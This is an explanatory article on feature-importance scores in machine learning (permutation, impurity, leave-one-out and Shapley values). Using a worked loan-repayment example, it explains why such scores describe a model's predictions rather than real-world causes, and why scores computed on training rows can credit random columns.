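# Can feature-importance scores computed on training data be read as the causes of a model's predictions?

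## What importance scores measure and what it means for an input to cause a prediction

Feature-importance methods in statistics and machine learning score each input of a predictive model by how much it matters to the model's predictions or to their accuracy. A bank with a loan-repayment model, for example, can score and rank every item on its application form. Analysts use these rankings to check whether a model behaves sensibly and to decide which data to measure carefully. People often take the top-ranked items to be the causes of the result, but this confuses two questions, because "the result" may mean the model's prediction or the event it predicts.

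### A fitted model and its errors

A fitted model is a function that takes one row of data, the values $x = (x_1, \dots, x_p)$ of $p$ features, and returns a prediction $f(x)$. A loss function $L(y, f(x))$ penalizes the gap between the prediction and the true outcome $y$, commonly by squaring it. Fitting means choosing $f$ so that the average loss is small over a set of past cases, called the training rows. Held-out rows are other past cases that the analyst does not use for fitting, and the loss on them estimates how well the model will do on new cases.

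An invented loan model will serve as illustration. The bank records what percentage of each loan the borrower repays, and its model has three inputs: income and existing debt, both in thousands of pounds, and the number of years the applicant has kept the same phone number. The third looks odd on a loan form. But people with settled lives tend to keep their numbers and also tend to repay, so it predicts well. Suppose that least squares, which picks the weights with the smallest total squared error, gives

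$$f = 50 + 0.4 \times \text{income} - 0.5 \times \text{debt} + 2 \times \text{phone years}.$$

The average applicant earns 40, owes 10 and has had the same number for five years. The model predicts repayment of 71% for this applicant. Its squared error averages 100 over the training rows, so its predictions are typically off by about ten percentage points.

### Four ways to score a feature

**Permutation importance** is the rise in a model's error when one feature's values are shuffled among the rows. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests, which are models that average the predictions of many decision trees. The idea behind it, as *A Random Forest Guided Tour* (2015) explains, is that rearranging the values of an unimportant variable should not make the predictions worse. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, write it for any model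 as

$$VI_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ L(y_i, f(x_i^{\pi,j})) - L(y_i, f(x_i)) \right],$$

where $x_i^{\pi,j}$ is row $i$ with somebody else's value in column $j$. In words: the loss after the shuffle minus the loss before it. The function $f$ stays the same throughout. Breiman computed the loss for each tree on the rows that tree had not trained on, and for other kinds of model the analyst may use either training or held-out rows.

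Hooker and Mentch show that, for a linear model fitted by least squares, shuffling a feature in the training rows raises the expected squared error per row by twice the squared weight times the feature's variance. If phone years have a weight of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, their score is 2 × 2² × 4² = 128. Phone years then rank above income, which has a standard deviation of 15 and scores 72, and debt, which has a standard deviation of 8 and scores 32.

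Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, report a ratio instead of a difference. They divide the expected loss with the feature scrambled by the expected loss without scrambling. A ratio of 1 means the model does not depend on the feature for its accuracy, and a ratio of 2 means scrambling doubles its loss. The phone number's ratio would be 228/100, or 2.28.

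**Impurity importance** applies only to models built from decision trees. A tree splits its rows in two by a threshold on one feature, splits each part again, and so on, and predicts the average outcome of the group in which a row ends up. Impurity measures how mixed the outcomes in a group are: their variance if the outcome is a number, or the mixing of classes if it is a category. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, set the calculation out in two steps. First comes the drop in impurity at a single split $t$,

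$$\Delta(t) = \text{Impurity}(t) - \frac{N(t^{\text{left}})}{N(t)}\,\text{Impurity}(t^{\text{left}}) - \frac{N(t^{\text{right}})}{N(t)}\,\text{Impurity}(t^{\text{right}}),$$

where $N(t)$ is the number of rows that reach the split. Then, for feature $k$, comes the sum over all the splits that use it, each weighted by the share of the $n$ rows that reach it:

$$\text{MDI}(k) = \sum_{t \text{ splits on } k} \frac{N(t)}{n}\, \Delta(t).$$

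For a forest, an input's score is the average of its scores across the trees. Suppose the bank grows a tree on 1,000 training rows in which repayment has a variance of 216. The first split, on phone years, sends 400 rows left, with a variance of 180, and 600 right, with a variance of 150. The weighted average of these variances is 162, so the split adds 54 to the score for phone years. A later split on income cuts the variance among the 400 rows from 180 to an average of 130. Because only four tenths of the rows reach this split, the drop of 50 adds 20 to the score for income.

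**Leave-one-feature-out importance** is the rise in error when the analyst refits the model without the feature. It usually goes by the abbreviation LOCO, for leave-one-covariate-out. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) sets it up by fitting the model twice on the same rows, once with every feature and once without feature $j$, and comparing the two absolute errors on a new row. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) gives the version for a general loss,

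$$\text{LOCO}_j = \mathbb{E}\left[ L(Y, f_{-j}(X_{-j})) - L(Y, f(X)) \right],$$

where $X_{-j}$ is the row without feature $j$ and $f_{-j}$ is the model refitted to such rows. If the bank's three inputs are unrelated to one another, dropping the phone number raises the average squared error by about 64, half of what shuffling did. The shuffled model still multiplies a wrong number by 2 and adds that mistake to its prediction. The refitted model simply does without.

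The **Shapley value** differs from the other three in that it explains one prediction at a time. It comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the widely used method SHAP on it. Imagine revealing an applicant's features to the model one by one and noting how far each revelation moves the expected prediction. The movement may depend on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all orders, of which three features have six. With $F$ for the full set of features, the formula is

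$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!} \left[ v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S) \right].$$

Here $v(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known, and the marginal and conditional value functions are two rules for filling in the other features. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$.

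For an applicant who earns 30, owes 20 and changed phone number two years ago, the model predicts 56%, which is 15 points below the average. Lundberg and Lee note that in a linear model with independent inputs, each Shapley value is the weight times the feature's distance from its mean. Income therefore accounts for 0.4 × (30 − 40) = −4 points, debt for −5 and the phone number for −6. These add up to −15, because Shapley values always sum to the difference between the prediction and the average. According to a theorem in the same paper, the Shapley value is the only method of splitting a prediction into a sum that has both this property and two others. To rank features by importance, analysts usually average the absolute Shapley values of each feature over many rows.

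| Feature | Weight in the model | Standard deviation | Permutation importance | Leave-one-feature-out importance | Shapley value for this applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone years | +2 | 4 | 128 | 64 | −6 |
| Income | +0.4 | 15 | 72 | 36 | −4 |
| Existing debt | −0.5 | 8 | 32 | 16 | −5 |

Debt did more than income to lower this particular prediction, although income ranks higher over the whole set of applicants.

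### Observing a value and setting it

Everything in the table comes from a formula and a file of past loans, whereas a causal claim is about what would happen if somebody acted. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) distinguishes "seeing" from "doing".

The technical term for doing is intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines intervening on a variable as setting its value by a process that overrides its usual causes without changing how the other variables are determined. In the entry's example, the flame of a gas grill normally depends on the gas level and the igniter. If a cook pours in kerosene and lights it with a match, the flame no longer depends on either. The new flame affects how the meat cooks but not the setting of the gas knob. In a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, the intervention erases the arrows into "flame"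 and keeps all the others. Randomised drug trials aim to intervene in the same way, by using a coin flip to decide who takes the drug so that education and health insurance no longer affect who does.

$P(Y \mid X = x)$ is the probability of $Y$ among cases where $X$ happens to equal $x$, and $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$ is the probability of $Y$ when someone sets $X$ to $x$.

A falling barometer predicts a storm but does not cause it. In this example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* takes from Jeffrey (1969), a drop in air pressure lowers the barometer reading and, shortly afterwards, brings a storm. In an invented version with numbers, pressure is low on 20% of days, the barometer is always correct, and storms come on 70% of low-pressure days and 5% of the others. The chance of a storm given a low reading is then 70%. If someone forced the reading down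 every morning, whatever the weather, it would no longer carry any information about the pressure, and the chance of a storm on a day with a low reading would be the ordinary rate, 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 5% = 18%. Forcing the reading up every morning would also give 18%.

*A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that, in general, when $X$ and $Y$ share a common cause and no arrow runs from $X$ to $Y$, $Y$ has the same distribution under $do(X = 1)$ and $do(X = 0)$. If $X$ is only observed, the distribution of $Y$ may still differ between the two values. Philosophers have used this idea to define a test of causation. By the criterion in Woodward (2007), $X$ causes $Y$ if some possible intervention on $X$ alone would leave $X$ and $Y$ correlated. By this test, air pressure causes storms but the barometer reading does not.

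### The model's output and the real outcome

Suppose a weather office feeds barometer readings into a forecasting model. If a technician replaces today's reading with a lower one and leaves the other inputs unchanged, the forecast chance of a storm jumps. By Woodward's criterion, the reading is a cause of the forecast, although it does not cause storms.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make this precise by giving each feature two symbols. $\tilde{X}_j$ is the true feature, a property of some object in the world, and $X_j$ is the value that someone plugs into the algorithm. In ordinary use the two are equal, which is why it is easy to forget that they are different things. The true features may have any causal relations whatever among themselves and with the outcome. They may share hidden causes, or the outcome may be what brings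 them about. The inputs, for their part, cause the output by construction, since the output is whatever $f$ computes from them. This one fact is all the causal knowledge that an analyst needs to work out the effect of setting some inputs, written $X_T$, to chosen values:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_T = x_T)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_T, X_{\bar{T}})].$$

On the right-hand side, the remaining inputs, $X_{\bar{T}}$, keep the joint distribution they have in the data, because overwriting one field of a form doesn't change the others.

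Two causal quantities follow, and they need separate names. The **causal contribution to the prediction** is the change in the model's output when one input is set to another value and the other inputs are held fixed:

$$f(x_j = b,\; x_{-j}) - f(x_j = a,\; x_{-j}).$$

The **real-world effect** is the change in the actual outcome when the quantity behind the feature changes in the world:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(\tilde{X}_j = b)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(\tilde{X}_j = a)].$$

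Anyone with access to the model can compute an input's effect on a prediction by running the model twice, changing only that input. Whether the thing that input describes affects the real outcome is a fact about borrowers or weather, and the model's code does not contain it.

In the loan model, changing the phone field from two years to eight raises the predicted repayment by 12 points for every applicant. But customers might not repay more if the bank paid them to keep their old numbers. If a long-held number is only a sign of a settled life, keeping it has no effect on repayment. The effect could also be slightly positive, say because the bank's payment reminders reach people whose numbers still work, but the field's weight in the model would still be 2.

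A real cause of an outcome can also contribute nothing to a model's prediction. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) gives the example of a regression for scurvy that leaves out vitamin C consumption and so cannot assign it any importance, even though it is decisive for the disease. Tešić and Hahn (2022) point out in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* that many fitting procedures penalise complexity, so they may discard or shrink a feature that is a real cause even when the analyst has included it. The scurvy paper still defends searching for the variables with the largest direct effect on $f$ as useful in itself, if only because it suggests what to investigate next.

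The two symbols also help resolve an apparent disagreement in the literature. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, hold that most attribution scores are causal with respect to the prediction only under assumptions about how the data arose. Janzing and colleagues need no such assumptions. Both can be right if they have different interventions in mind. Suppose an applicant's real income rises by ten thousand. She may use some of it to pay off part of her debt, which changes two fields on her next application, so predicting her new score requires knowing how income affects debt. That knowledge isn't needed if someone edits only the income field, which is the kind of intervention the causal contribution defined above refers to.

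### Why "importance" sounds like "cause"

None of the four formulas includes an intervention in the world. The word "importance" suggests one, since in ordinary speech the important factors in a result are the ones worth acting on. Its technical use is also loose. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) find in *Null importance* that it covers statistical association, predictive value, dependence of the function on an input, and causal effect. Fisher and colleagues call their own measure "model reliance" instead.

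Users do mistake one sense for the other. In the interviews behind *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to non-specialists, participants saw a bar chart of importance scores. One of them, thinking about how to improve her health, said the chart showed the main factors the AI had used, "so you could target the biggest factors." The researchers call this a causal illusion and suggest that interfaces warn against it.

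One remark in an interview is weak evidence, but Tešić and Hahn tested a related inference experimentally. They asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary, on nine factors, including an advanced degree, an office plant, expensive haircuts and a rented penthouse. A control group heard nothing about AI. A second group learned that an AI system had used these factors to predict that Tom's salary was below £30,000. A third group learned this too, and also read a statement for each factor, such as that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had rented a penthouse. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they would recommend that Tom take each step in the hope of earning more.

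Knowing the prediction alone made no detectable difference to participants' recommendations (p = .74), but the explanations clearly raised them (p < .001), apparently across the factors. The second and third groups did not differ significantly in how predictive they thought the factors were, so the explanations had not simply convinced people that the factors were better predictors. People therefore took sentences about a model's output as advice about the world, even where the causation plausibly runs the other way, from a high salary to the penthouse. The explanations were "if he had" sentences, which sound more causal than a bar chart, so the result may overstate how a bare ranking affects readers. In a second experiment, reminding participants that AI systems capture correlations and not necessarily causes weakened the effect.

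Applied papers now often include a similar reminder. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, which predicts live births after fertility treatment, reports high SHAP importance for embryo quality and the woman's age, but cautions that this is no evidence that modifying such a variable would change the chance of a birth. Other researchers aim to rank real-world effects from the start. *FADO* (2026) trains a model on simulated datasets to estimate from a new table of data how intervening on each feature would affect the outcome. Its rankings differ qualitatively from those of the usual predictive scores.

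Anyone using an ordinary importance ranking has to decide whether it is meant to support the claim that changing an input would change the model's output, or the claim that changing the thing the input records would change what happens in the world.

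## Stating which claim the ranking is meant to support

A good way to decide which claim a ranking is meant to support is to write down what a score of zero would mean. "Phone years are important" is vague, but denying it requires saying what phone years don't do. They might not help predict who will repay, might not be used in the bank's formula, or might not affect whether people repay. Raskutti and colleagues build a framework on this idea, which they borrow from the null hypothesis of classical statistics, a statement of what the absence of an effect would look like. They define five main senses in which a feature can be irrelevant.

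### Five ways for a feature not to matter

A feature has no **marginal association** with the outcome if the two are statistically independent:

$$Y \perp X_j.$$

Someone who knew only how long an applicant had kept a phone number could then guess repayment no better than someone who knew nothing.

It has no **conditional association** if it adds no information once all the other features are known:

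$$Y \perp X_j \mid X_{-j}.$$

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a doctor who has measured several biomarkers. Her question is about marginal association if she wants to know which of them go with a disease, and about conditional association if she wants to know whether the laboratory could stop measuring one of them.

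The third sense concerns **achievable accuracy**. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the class of models that the analyst is willing to fit, such as all linear models. Let $R^*$ be the lowest expected loss that any model in the class can reach, and $R^*_{-j}$ the lowest that it can reach without feature $j$. The feature is irrelevant if

$$R^*_{-j} = R^*.$$

The answer may change with the class of models and with the loss.

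A feature is irrelevant to the **fitted function** if the function ignores it, so that for some $g$

$$f(x) = g(x_{-j}) \quad \text{for all } x.$$

This definition doesn't involve the outcome or the data. It also has a local version, in which $f$ is flat in the feature around a particular input. For example, phone years might affect a model's predictions for everyone except rich applicants.

Last, a feature has no **effect under intervention** if setting it to one value or another leaves the distribution of the outcome unchanged:

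$$P(Y \mid do(X_j = a)) = P(Y \mid do(X_j = b)) \quad \text{for all } a, b.$$

In the loan example, phone years matter in the first four senses and perhaps not in the fifth.

The choice can matter legally and morally. Raskutti and colleagues point out that several rival definitions of a fair algorithm require a protected attribute, such as sex, to be irrelevant in one of these senses. Demographic parity requires the model's predictions to be independent of the attribute, while counterfactual fairness requires that intervening on the attribute would not change them. A model can meet one requirement and fail the other, so the claim that "the model doesn't use sex" can't be checked until it specifies which sense is meant.

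### When the notions coincide

Irrelevance to the function and the absence of conditional association are the same thing if the outcome is an exact function of the features, $Y = f(X)$, and no feature is redundant. To see why, look only at cases that share the same values of all the other features. Because the feature is not redundant, it still varies among them. If the outcome doesn't vary with it, $f$ must be flat in that direction, and if $f$ is flat, the outcome cannot vary with it. (The proof also needs some smoothness in $f$.)

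When features are redundant, a function can depend on a feature that has no conditional association with the outcome. Suppose a file holds the same quantity in two columns and the outcome is $f = \tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2$. Given either column, the other adds no information, so neither has a conditional association with the outcome. Yet $f(0,0) = 0$ and $f(2,0) = 1$, so the function depends on $x_1$ and, by symmetry, on $x_2$. The analyst could safely delete either column and refit, but a typing error in either would change the prediction.

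Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) prove in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* that the two notions still coincide when outcomes are noisy, if the noise is independent of the features and adds to $m(X)$. Here $m(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$ is the average outcome for cases with features $x$. The two notions can differ when a feature affects only the spread of the outcome. In an example from Ewald and colleagues, $X_2$ sets the mean of $Y$ and $X_1$ sets its variance. The best prediction under squared error is then $X_2$ alone, although $X_1$ is informative about how wrong that prediction is likely to be. The equivalence also concerns the ideal function $m$, and a model fitted to a finite sample may depend on features that don't affect $m$.

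A feature improves achievable accuracy exactly when it is conditionally associated with the outcome, provided two conditions hold. First, the class of models must be rich enough to contain the outcome's true distribution, both with the feature and without it. Second, the loss must be a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one that a forecaster can minimise only by reporting the true probabilities. Logarithmic loss meets the second condition, but squared error on a numerical outcome depends only on predicting the mean correctly, so it can't detect a feature like $X_1$ in the last example.

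Raskutti and colleagues give an example in which the model class is too limited. Let $X_1$ be uniform between −1 and 1, and let both $X_2$ and $Y$ equal $X_1^2$. Because $X_2$ is the square of $X_1$, it adds no information once $X_1$ is known. A linear model predicts $Y$ perfectly when given $X_2$. But it cannot square $X_1$, so without $X_2$ it can do no better than predict the average, 1/3, every time, for a mean squared error of about 0.09.

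If a lottery assigns a feature's values, the feature's marginal association with $Y$ matches the effect of intervening on it, because $P(Y \mid X_j = x)$ then equals $P(Y \mid do(X_j = x))$ for every value the lottery can produce. Without randomisation, either can occur without the other. For example, a barometer's reading is associated with storms but has no effect on them.

Conditional association is an even worse guide to effects. Raskutti and colleagues give the chain $X \to M \to Y$, in which $X$ affects $Y$ only through $M$. If income affects repayment only through savings, for instance, raising incomes would raise repayment, but adding income to a model that already includes savings would not improve its predictions.

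When features are independent of one another, a feature with no conditional association has no marginal association either, but the converse fails. For example, let $Y$ be 1 if two fair coin tosses differ and 0 if they match, which is the exclusive-or function. The chance that $Y = 1$ is one half whether the first coin shows heads or tails, so the first coin has no marginal association with $Y$, and by symmetry neither has the second. An analyst who screened features one at a time would discard both coins, even though together they determine $Y$ completely.

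### When the outcome is the model's own output

So far $Y$ has been the real outcome. If the model's output takes its place, the causal notion becomes much easier to handle. An input has no effect on the output, with the other inputs held fixed, if

$$f(a, x_{-j}) = f(b, x_{-j}) \quad \text{for all } a, b \text{ and } x_{-j},$$

which is just another way of writing that $f(x) = g(x_{-j})$. For the model's output, then, "has an effect under intervention" and "the function depends on it" are the same claim.

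*CAFÉ* (2025), a method for testing whether a model has unlearned something, separates this direct effect from a total effect. In the total effect, features that the changed one affects can change too, as an applicant's debt may after a real pay rise.

The phrase "with the other inputs held fixed" matters even when the inputs are independent. Suppose a model computes the exclusive-or of two independent, fair coin flips. Changing the first input changes the output in every row. But half of the outputs are expected to be 1 whether the first input is set to heads in every row or to tails in every row, so an analyst who compared only the totals would miss the effect. Raskutti and colleagues list the features of an exclusive-or simulation as causally relevant. That is right if the other feature stays fixed, but their formal definition of a causal effect compares whole distributions, and by that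 definition these features have no effect.

### What each score targets

| Score | Notion it targets | If the score is not zero | If the score is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Dependence of the fitted function, so far as it affects the error | The model uses the feature | The model may still use it, to no benefit |
| Leave-one-feature-out importance | Achievable accuracy | Models of this class predict worse without it | The class can do without it, perhaps because another feature stands in |
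| Average absolute Shapley value, marginal value function | Dependence of the fitted function | The model uses the feature | The model ignores it, unless contributions cancel in every row |
| Impurity importance | No single notion | Some tree split on it | No tree split on it |

The entries do not account for sampling error. The table has no row for marginal association, which an analyst would measure with a correlation, mutual information or a model fitted to the feature alone. It also has no row for a feature's effect on the real outcome.

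Leave-one-feature-out importance has the simplest justification, because in the population it is by definition $R^*_{-j} - R^*$. Impurity importance is the hardest to interpret. If two features are identical and each predicts the outcome perfectly, some trees in a forest will split on one and some on the other. Both features then get positive scores, and their relative sizes depend on how the software breaks ties.

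Ewald and colleagues note that the usual ranking by average absolute Shapley value does not use the true outcomes, so a feature can rank first even if the model predicts badly. A feature that the model does not use can still receive credit under the conditional value function, but not under the marginal one.

The interpretation of permutation importance is disputed. Shuffling a feature that the model ignores changes no prediction, so a non-zero score shows that the model uses the feature, but not that the feature is related to the outcome. In a counterexample by Ewald and colleagues, $X_1$ and $Y$ are independent with variance 1, $X_2$ is an exact copy of $X_1$, and the model predicts $x_1 - x_2$. On real rows the prediction is always 0 and the mean squared error is 1. Shuffling $X_1$ raises the error to 3, so a feature unrelated to the outcome gets a score of 2. A feature that the model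 uses can also get a score of zero. If a model adds some multiple of pure noise to its predictions, shuffling the noise makes them no worse on average for new cases, so the noise gets a score of zero.

Ewald and colleagues conclude that permutation importance gives information only about marginal association, and only if the feature is independent of the others among cases with the same outcome. Reyero Lobo and colleagues disagree. They prove that for the ideal function $m$, under the noise condition above, the score is zero exactly when the feature has no conditional association with the outcome. By the time the score is computed, fitting has filtered out the features that add nothing. In their tests on bicycle rental data, the variable "year" had a permutation importance of about zero, whereas a model fitted to "year" alone gave it some importance.

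The two positions are compatible, because one concerns the ideal function and the other concerns any model someone might have in practice. Reyero Lobo and colleagues also exclude features that are exact functions of others, which rules out the counterexample as stated. In practice, though, near-copies can cause the same problem. Ewald and colleagues fitted a linear model to data with two almost identical features, neither related to the outcome. The fitted model contained the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$, and both features appeared relevant when shuffled. A permutation score is therefore evidence about the data only to the extent that the analyst has reason to think the model is close to ideal.

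The claim should therefore also state whether it is about one fitted model, the learning procedure that produced it, or the ideal prediction function of the population. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *xplainfi*, a software package for computing importance scores. A claim about one fitted model requires only that model. A claim about the procedure usually requires refitting on resampled data, and a claim about the population requires the strongest predictor the analyst can build.

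Some differences between methods disappear at the population level. Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that, for the ideal function and squared error, redrawing a feature's values from cases that match on every other feature raises the error by exactly twice the leave-one-feature-out score. In the loan model, phone years scores 128 when shuffled and 64 when left out. The model's inputs are unrelated, so ordinary shuffling is equivalent to redrawing from matched cases.

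### Simulated proxies, duplicates and chains

Raskutti and colleagues used simulated data, for which they knew the true response function, to test how much the choice of notion of importance matters. Each dataset had 50, 500 or 5,000 rows and 18 features, six with a designed structure and twelve of pure noise. For scores that need only a prediction function, such as permutation importance, they used the true response function instead of a fitted model. They used gradient-boosted trees for scores based on achievable accuracy and a fitted decision tree for impurity importance. Most of the differences between scores therefore reflect what the scores measure, not how well the models were trained.

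In one design, three features affected the outcome, and each had a highly correlated proxy that did not. Scoring features by their correlation with the outcome made the proxies look important. The lasso, a linear regression that shrinks weak coefficients to zero, gave the proxies zero importance. So did knockoffs, a method that compares each feature with a synthetic stand-in that has the same correlations but no link to the outcome, and it separated the proxies from the real features more clearly in larger samples. Permutation importance had to give the proxies zero here because the true function does not contain them. A bank with a fitted model can't count on this, because its model may have split the weight between a feature and its proxy.

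In another design, the outcome depended on the average of each of three pairs of nearly identical features. Permutation importance and impurity importance gave both members of each pair high scores. Leave-one-feature-out importance gave all six features low scores, because the other member of the pair made up for the missing one, and estimation error gave the noise features scores of similar size. Someone who read the leave-one-feature-out ranking as a list of what drives the outcome would conclude that none of the features do. The lasso gave the second member of each pair a coefficient of zero.

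**Mediated chains.** Two chains, each with three features, led to the outcome, and only the last link in each chain entered the response function directly. The earlier links scored as important under both correlation and SAGE, a relative of SHAP that divides up a model's accuracy instead of its output. SAGE averages a feature's contribution over all sets of other features, including sets without the later links, where an earlier link is still useful. MinSHAP, which takes the smallest of these contributions instead of the average, assigned no importance to the intermediate links.

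Raskutti and colleagues rate SAGE the worst performer on the chains. That verdict holds if the ranking is meant to show which features a prediction needs. If it is meant to show where to intervene, SAGE's high scores for the earlier links are correct, because those links are real causes. But SAGE can also credit a feature that is only correlated with a cause. Reyero Lobo and colleagues ran it on two features with a correlation of 0.6, only one of which determined the outcome, and both received credit. A reader therefore cannot tell from a high SAGE score whether a feature is an early cause or a proxy.

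MinSHAP has the opposite weakness. In the proxy design, it gave every feature a score of zero, including the three that drove the outcome, because each added so little once its proxy was present.

Rankings from real data differ in the same way. Raskutti and colleagues trained a random forest to distinguish 362 ductal from 99 lobular tumours using 300 molecular features, and scored the features with twelve methods. Integrated gradients, which adds up a model's slope along a path from a reference input to the actual one, rated the protein beta-catenin highly, and the predicted probability of a tumour type changed abruptly with the protein's level. Knockoffs found no association between beta-catenin and tumour type given the other features. Knockoffs and the lasso both rated highly a microRNA to which the forest's predictions barely responded. A laboratory choosing molecules for its next experiment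 would get a different list from each method, and the comparison cannot show which method was right because nobody knows the true answer for these tumours.

### Turning unsupported sentences into testable ones

Sarpong and Commey list three kinds of sentence from published applied papers that, in their view, no standard attribution method supports without strong further assumptions. The applicant with a predicted repayment of 56% and Shapley values of −4 for income, −5 for debt and −6 for phone years can illustrate how to correct them.

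One faulty sentence treats the score as a change per unit: "one more year with the same number would change the prediction by −6 points." Even the sign is wrong, because the weight on phone years is +2 and the −6 comes from comparing her two years with the average of five. The testable version is "if the phone field read three instead of two and the other fields stayed the same, the model would predict 58%." Running the model twice is enough to check this. In a model with curves or interactions, the answer would hold only for this applicant and this step, and a general claim would need the same check on many rows.

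Another claim is that a feature caused the prediction, as in "her short phone history caused the low score." This claim leaves out what her history is being compared with. Sarpong and Commey show how much the comparison matters, using the model $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). Each feature gets half the credit when the reference point is (0, 0), but the second feature gets all of it when the reference point is (1, 0).

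Suppose the bank refuses any loan applicant whose predicted repayment is below 60%. A testable claim would be "if the phone field had read five, the average, the model would have predicted 62% and the bank would have lent." This is true, but an average income would have brought her to 60% and an average debt to 61%, so changing either of those fields would also have got her the loan. That was not clear from the word "caused."

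The remaining sentence, "phone years matter more than income for repayment," is about the world rather than the model. It could mean that a model of the same kind, refitted without phone years, would make larger errors on new applicants than one refitted without income. The bank can test this with the data it has, and the leave-one-feature-out scores of 64 and 36 support it. Or it could mean that getting customers to keep their numbers for three more years would raise repayment by more than an extra ten thousand pounds of income would. The size of both changes has to be stated because years and pounds have no common scale. The bank cannot test this second claim by running the model. It would need evidence of what happens to repayment when customers' phone histories or incomes actually change.

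## Choosing between training rows and held-out rows

The bank can compute feature importances on the loans it used to fit the model or on loans it set aside. The choice hardly matters for the three-input loan formula, because a formula with four fitted numbers can't memorise a thousand borrowers. A forest of deep trees can memorise them, and its training-set importances may then rank a column of random numbers near the top. That ranking would be wrong as a list of what drives repayment, though it would still partly describe how the model makes its predictions.

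### How a random column earns credit

Suppose a growing tree has reached a group of four borrowers, two of whom repaid and two of whom defaulted. The Gini index, a common measure of impurity for categories, is the chance that two borrowers drawn at random from the group, with replacement, had different outcomes, which here is 0.5. The tree can split the group on either of two useless features, a coin toss that gave two borrowers heads and two tails, or a random number that is different for each borrower.

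The coin gives only one way to split the group. Two heads can fall among four borrowers in six equally likely ways. In two of them, the coin happens to separate the repayers from the defaulters, and impurity drops by 0.5. In the other four, each side has one borrower of each kind, and impurity doesn't drop. The average drop is 0.167.

The random number puts the borrowers in a random order, giving three possible thresholds. In two of the six possible orders of outcomes, the middle threshold separates the outcomes perfectly, for a drop of 0.5. In the other four, the best threshold cuts off a single borrower at one end, for a drop of 0.167. The best drop therefore averages 0.278 and is never zero. The tree uses the split with the larger drop, which comes from the random number two thirds of the time and from the coin two ninths of the time, and the two tie in the remaining cases.

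Neither feature is related to repayment. The random number scores higher because, as *Conditional Inference Trees and Forests for Feature Selection* (2026) explains, standard trees choose the feature and the threshold in a single search, so a feature with more thresholds has more chances to produce a large drop. More data does not remove this preference. *Just add noise* (2026) proves that if a dataset mixes continuous and categorical features and none of them helps predict the outcome, the probability that a tree's first split uses a continuous one tends to one as the number of rows grows. The drops do get smaller with more rows, however. A split chosen without using the outcomes still lowers their variance by chance, on average by a fraction of about $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of rows in the group. This reduction is negligible in a group of a thousand rows but large, about 10%, in a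 group of ten.

Deep trees consist mostly of small groups, so they make many such splits. For each split, impurity importance adds the drop in impurity to the feature's score, measured on the same rows used to choose the split. That drop can't be negative, so later splits never lower a feature's score. Li and colleagues point out that if every feature is noise and the tree keeps splitting until each row has its own group, the features' importances add up to the whole variance of the outcome. In the bank's tree that variance was 216, whereas the first split on phone years added 54 to that feature's score.

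Li and colleagues also proved a bound on the problem in June 2019. Let $G_0$ be the total impurity importance of all the noise features in a tree. For trees with $n$ rows, $p$ features, a maximum depth of $d_n$ and at least $m_n$ rows in every final group, or leaf, the expected value of $G_0$ in even the worst tree is at most

$$C\,\frac{d_n \log(np)}{m_n}$$

for some constant $C$. The proof counts the different groups of rows that a tree could carve out, of which there are at most about $(np)^{d_n}$. More possible groups means more chances for one of them to look pure by luck, and taking the logarithm of the count gives the top of the fraction. The leaf size in the denominator does most of the work in practice: requiring 20 rows per leaf instead of one makes the bound 20 times smaller at the same depth. If all the features are categories with a limited number of values, $\log(np)$ shrinks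 to $\log p$, in line with the preference for many-valued features. The theorem assumes that the noise features are independent of the real ones, which actual data often violate.

### A random column on the Titanic

The machine-learning library scikit-learn uses impurity importance by default for its forests, but its documentation includes a cautionary example, *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)*. The task is to predict which Titanic passengers survived from features such as sex, ticket class, age and fare. The developers add two columns unrelated to survival, a random number that is different for every passenger and a random category with three values.

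A random forest classifies 100% of the training passengers correctly and 81.4% of the held-out ones. The numerical features, including the random number column, have the highest impurity importance. The random category column scores much lower, but still above zero. Permutation importance on the held-out passengers is highest for sex and ticket class and close to zero for both random columns.

The developers then compute permutation importance on the training passengers as well, and both random columns score well above their held-out values. The forest, features and formula are the same in both calculations, so the increase comes from the change of rows. Impurity importance therefore has two separate faults in this example. It favours columns with many distinct values, which is why the random number scores higher than the random category, and it scores splits on training rows, which is why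 either scores above zero.

When the developers require at least 20 passengers in each leaf, accuracy is 0.810 on the training rows and 0.832 on the held-out rows. The random columns lose importance on both sets. Held-out accuracy does not fall, so what the first forest learned from the random columns did not help predict survival.

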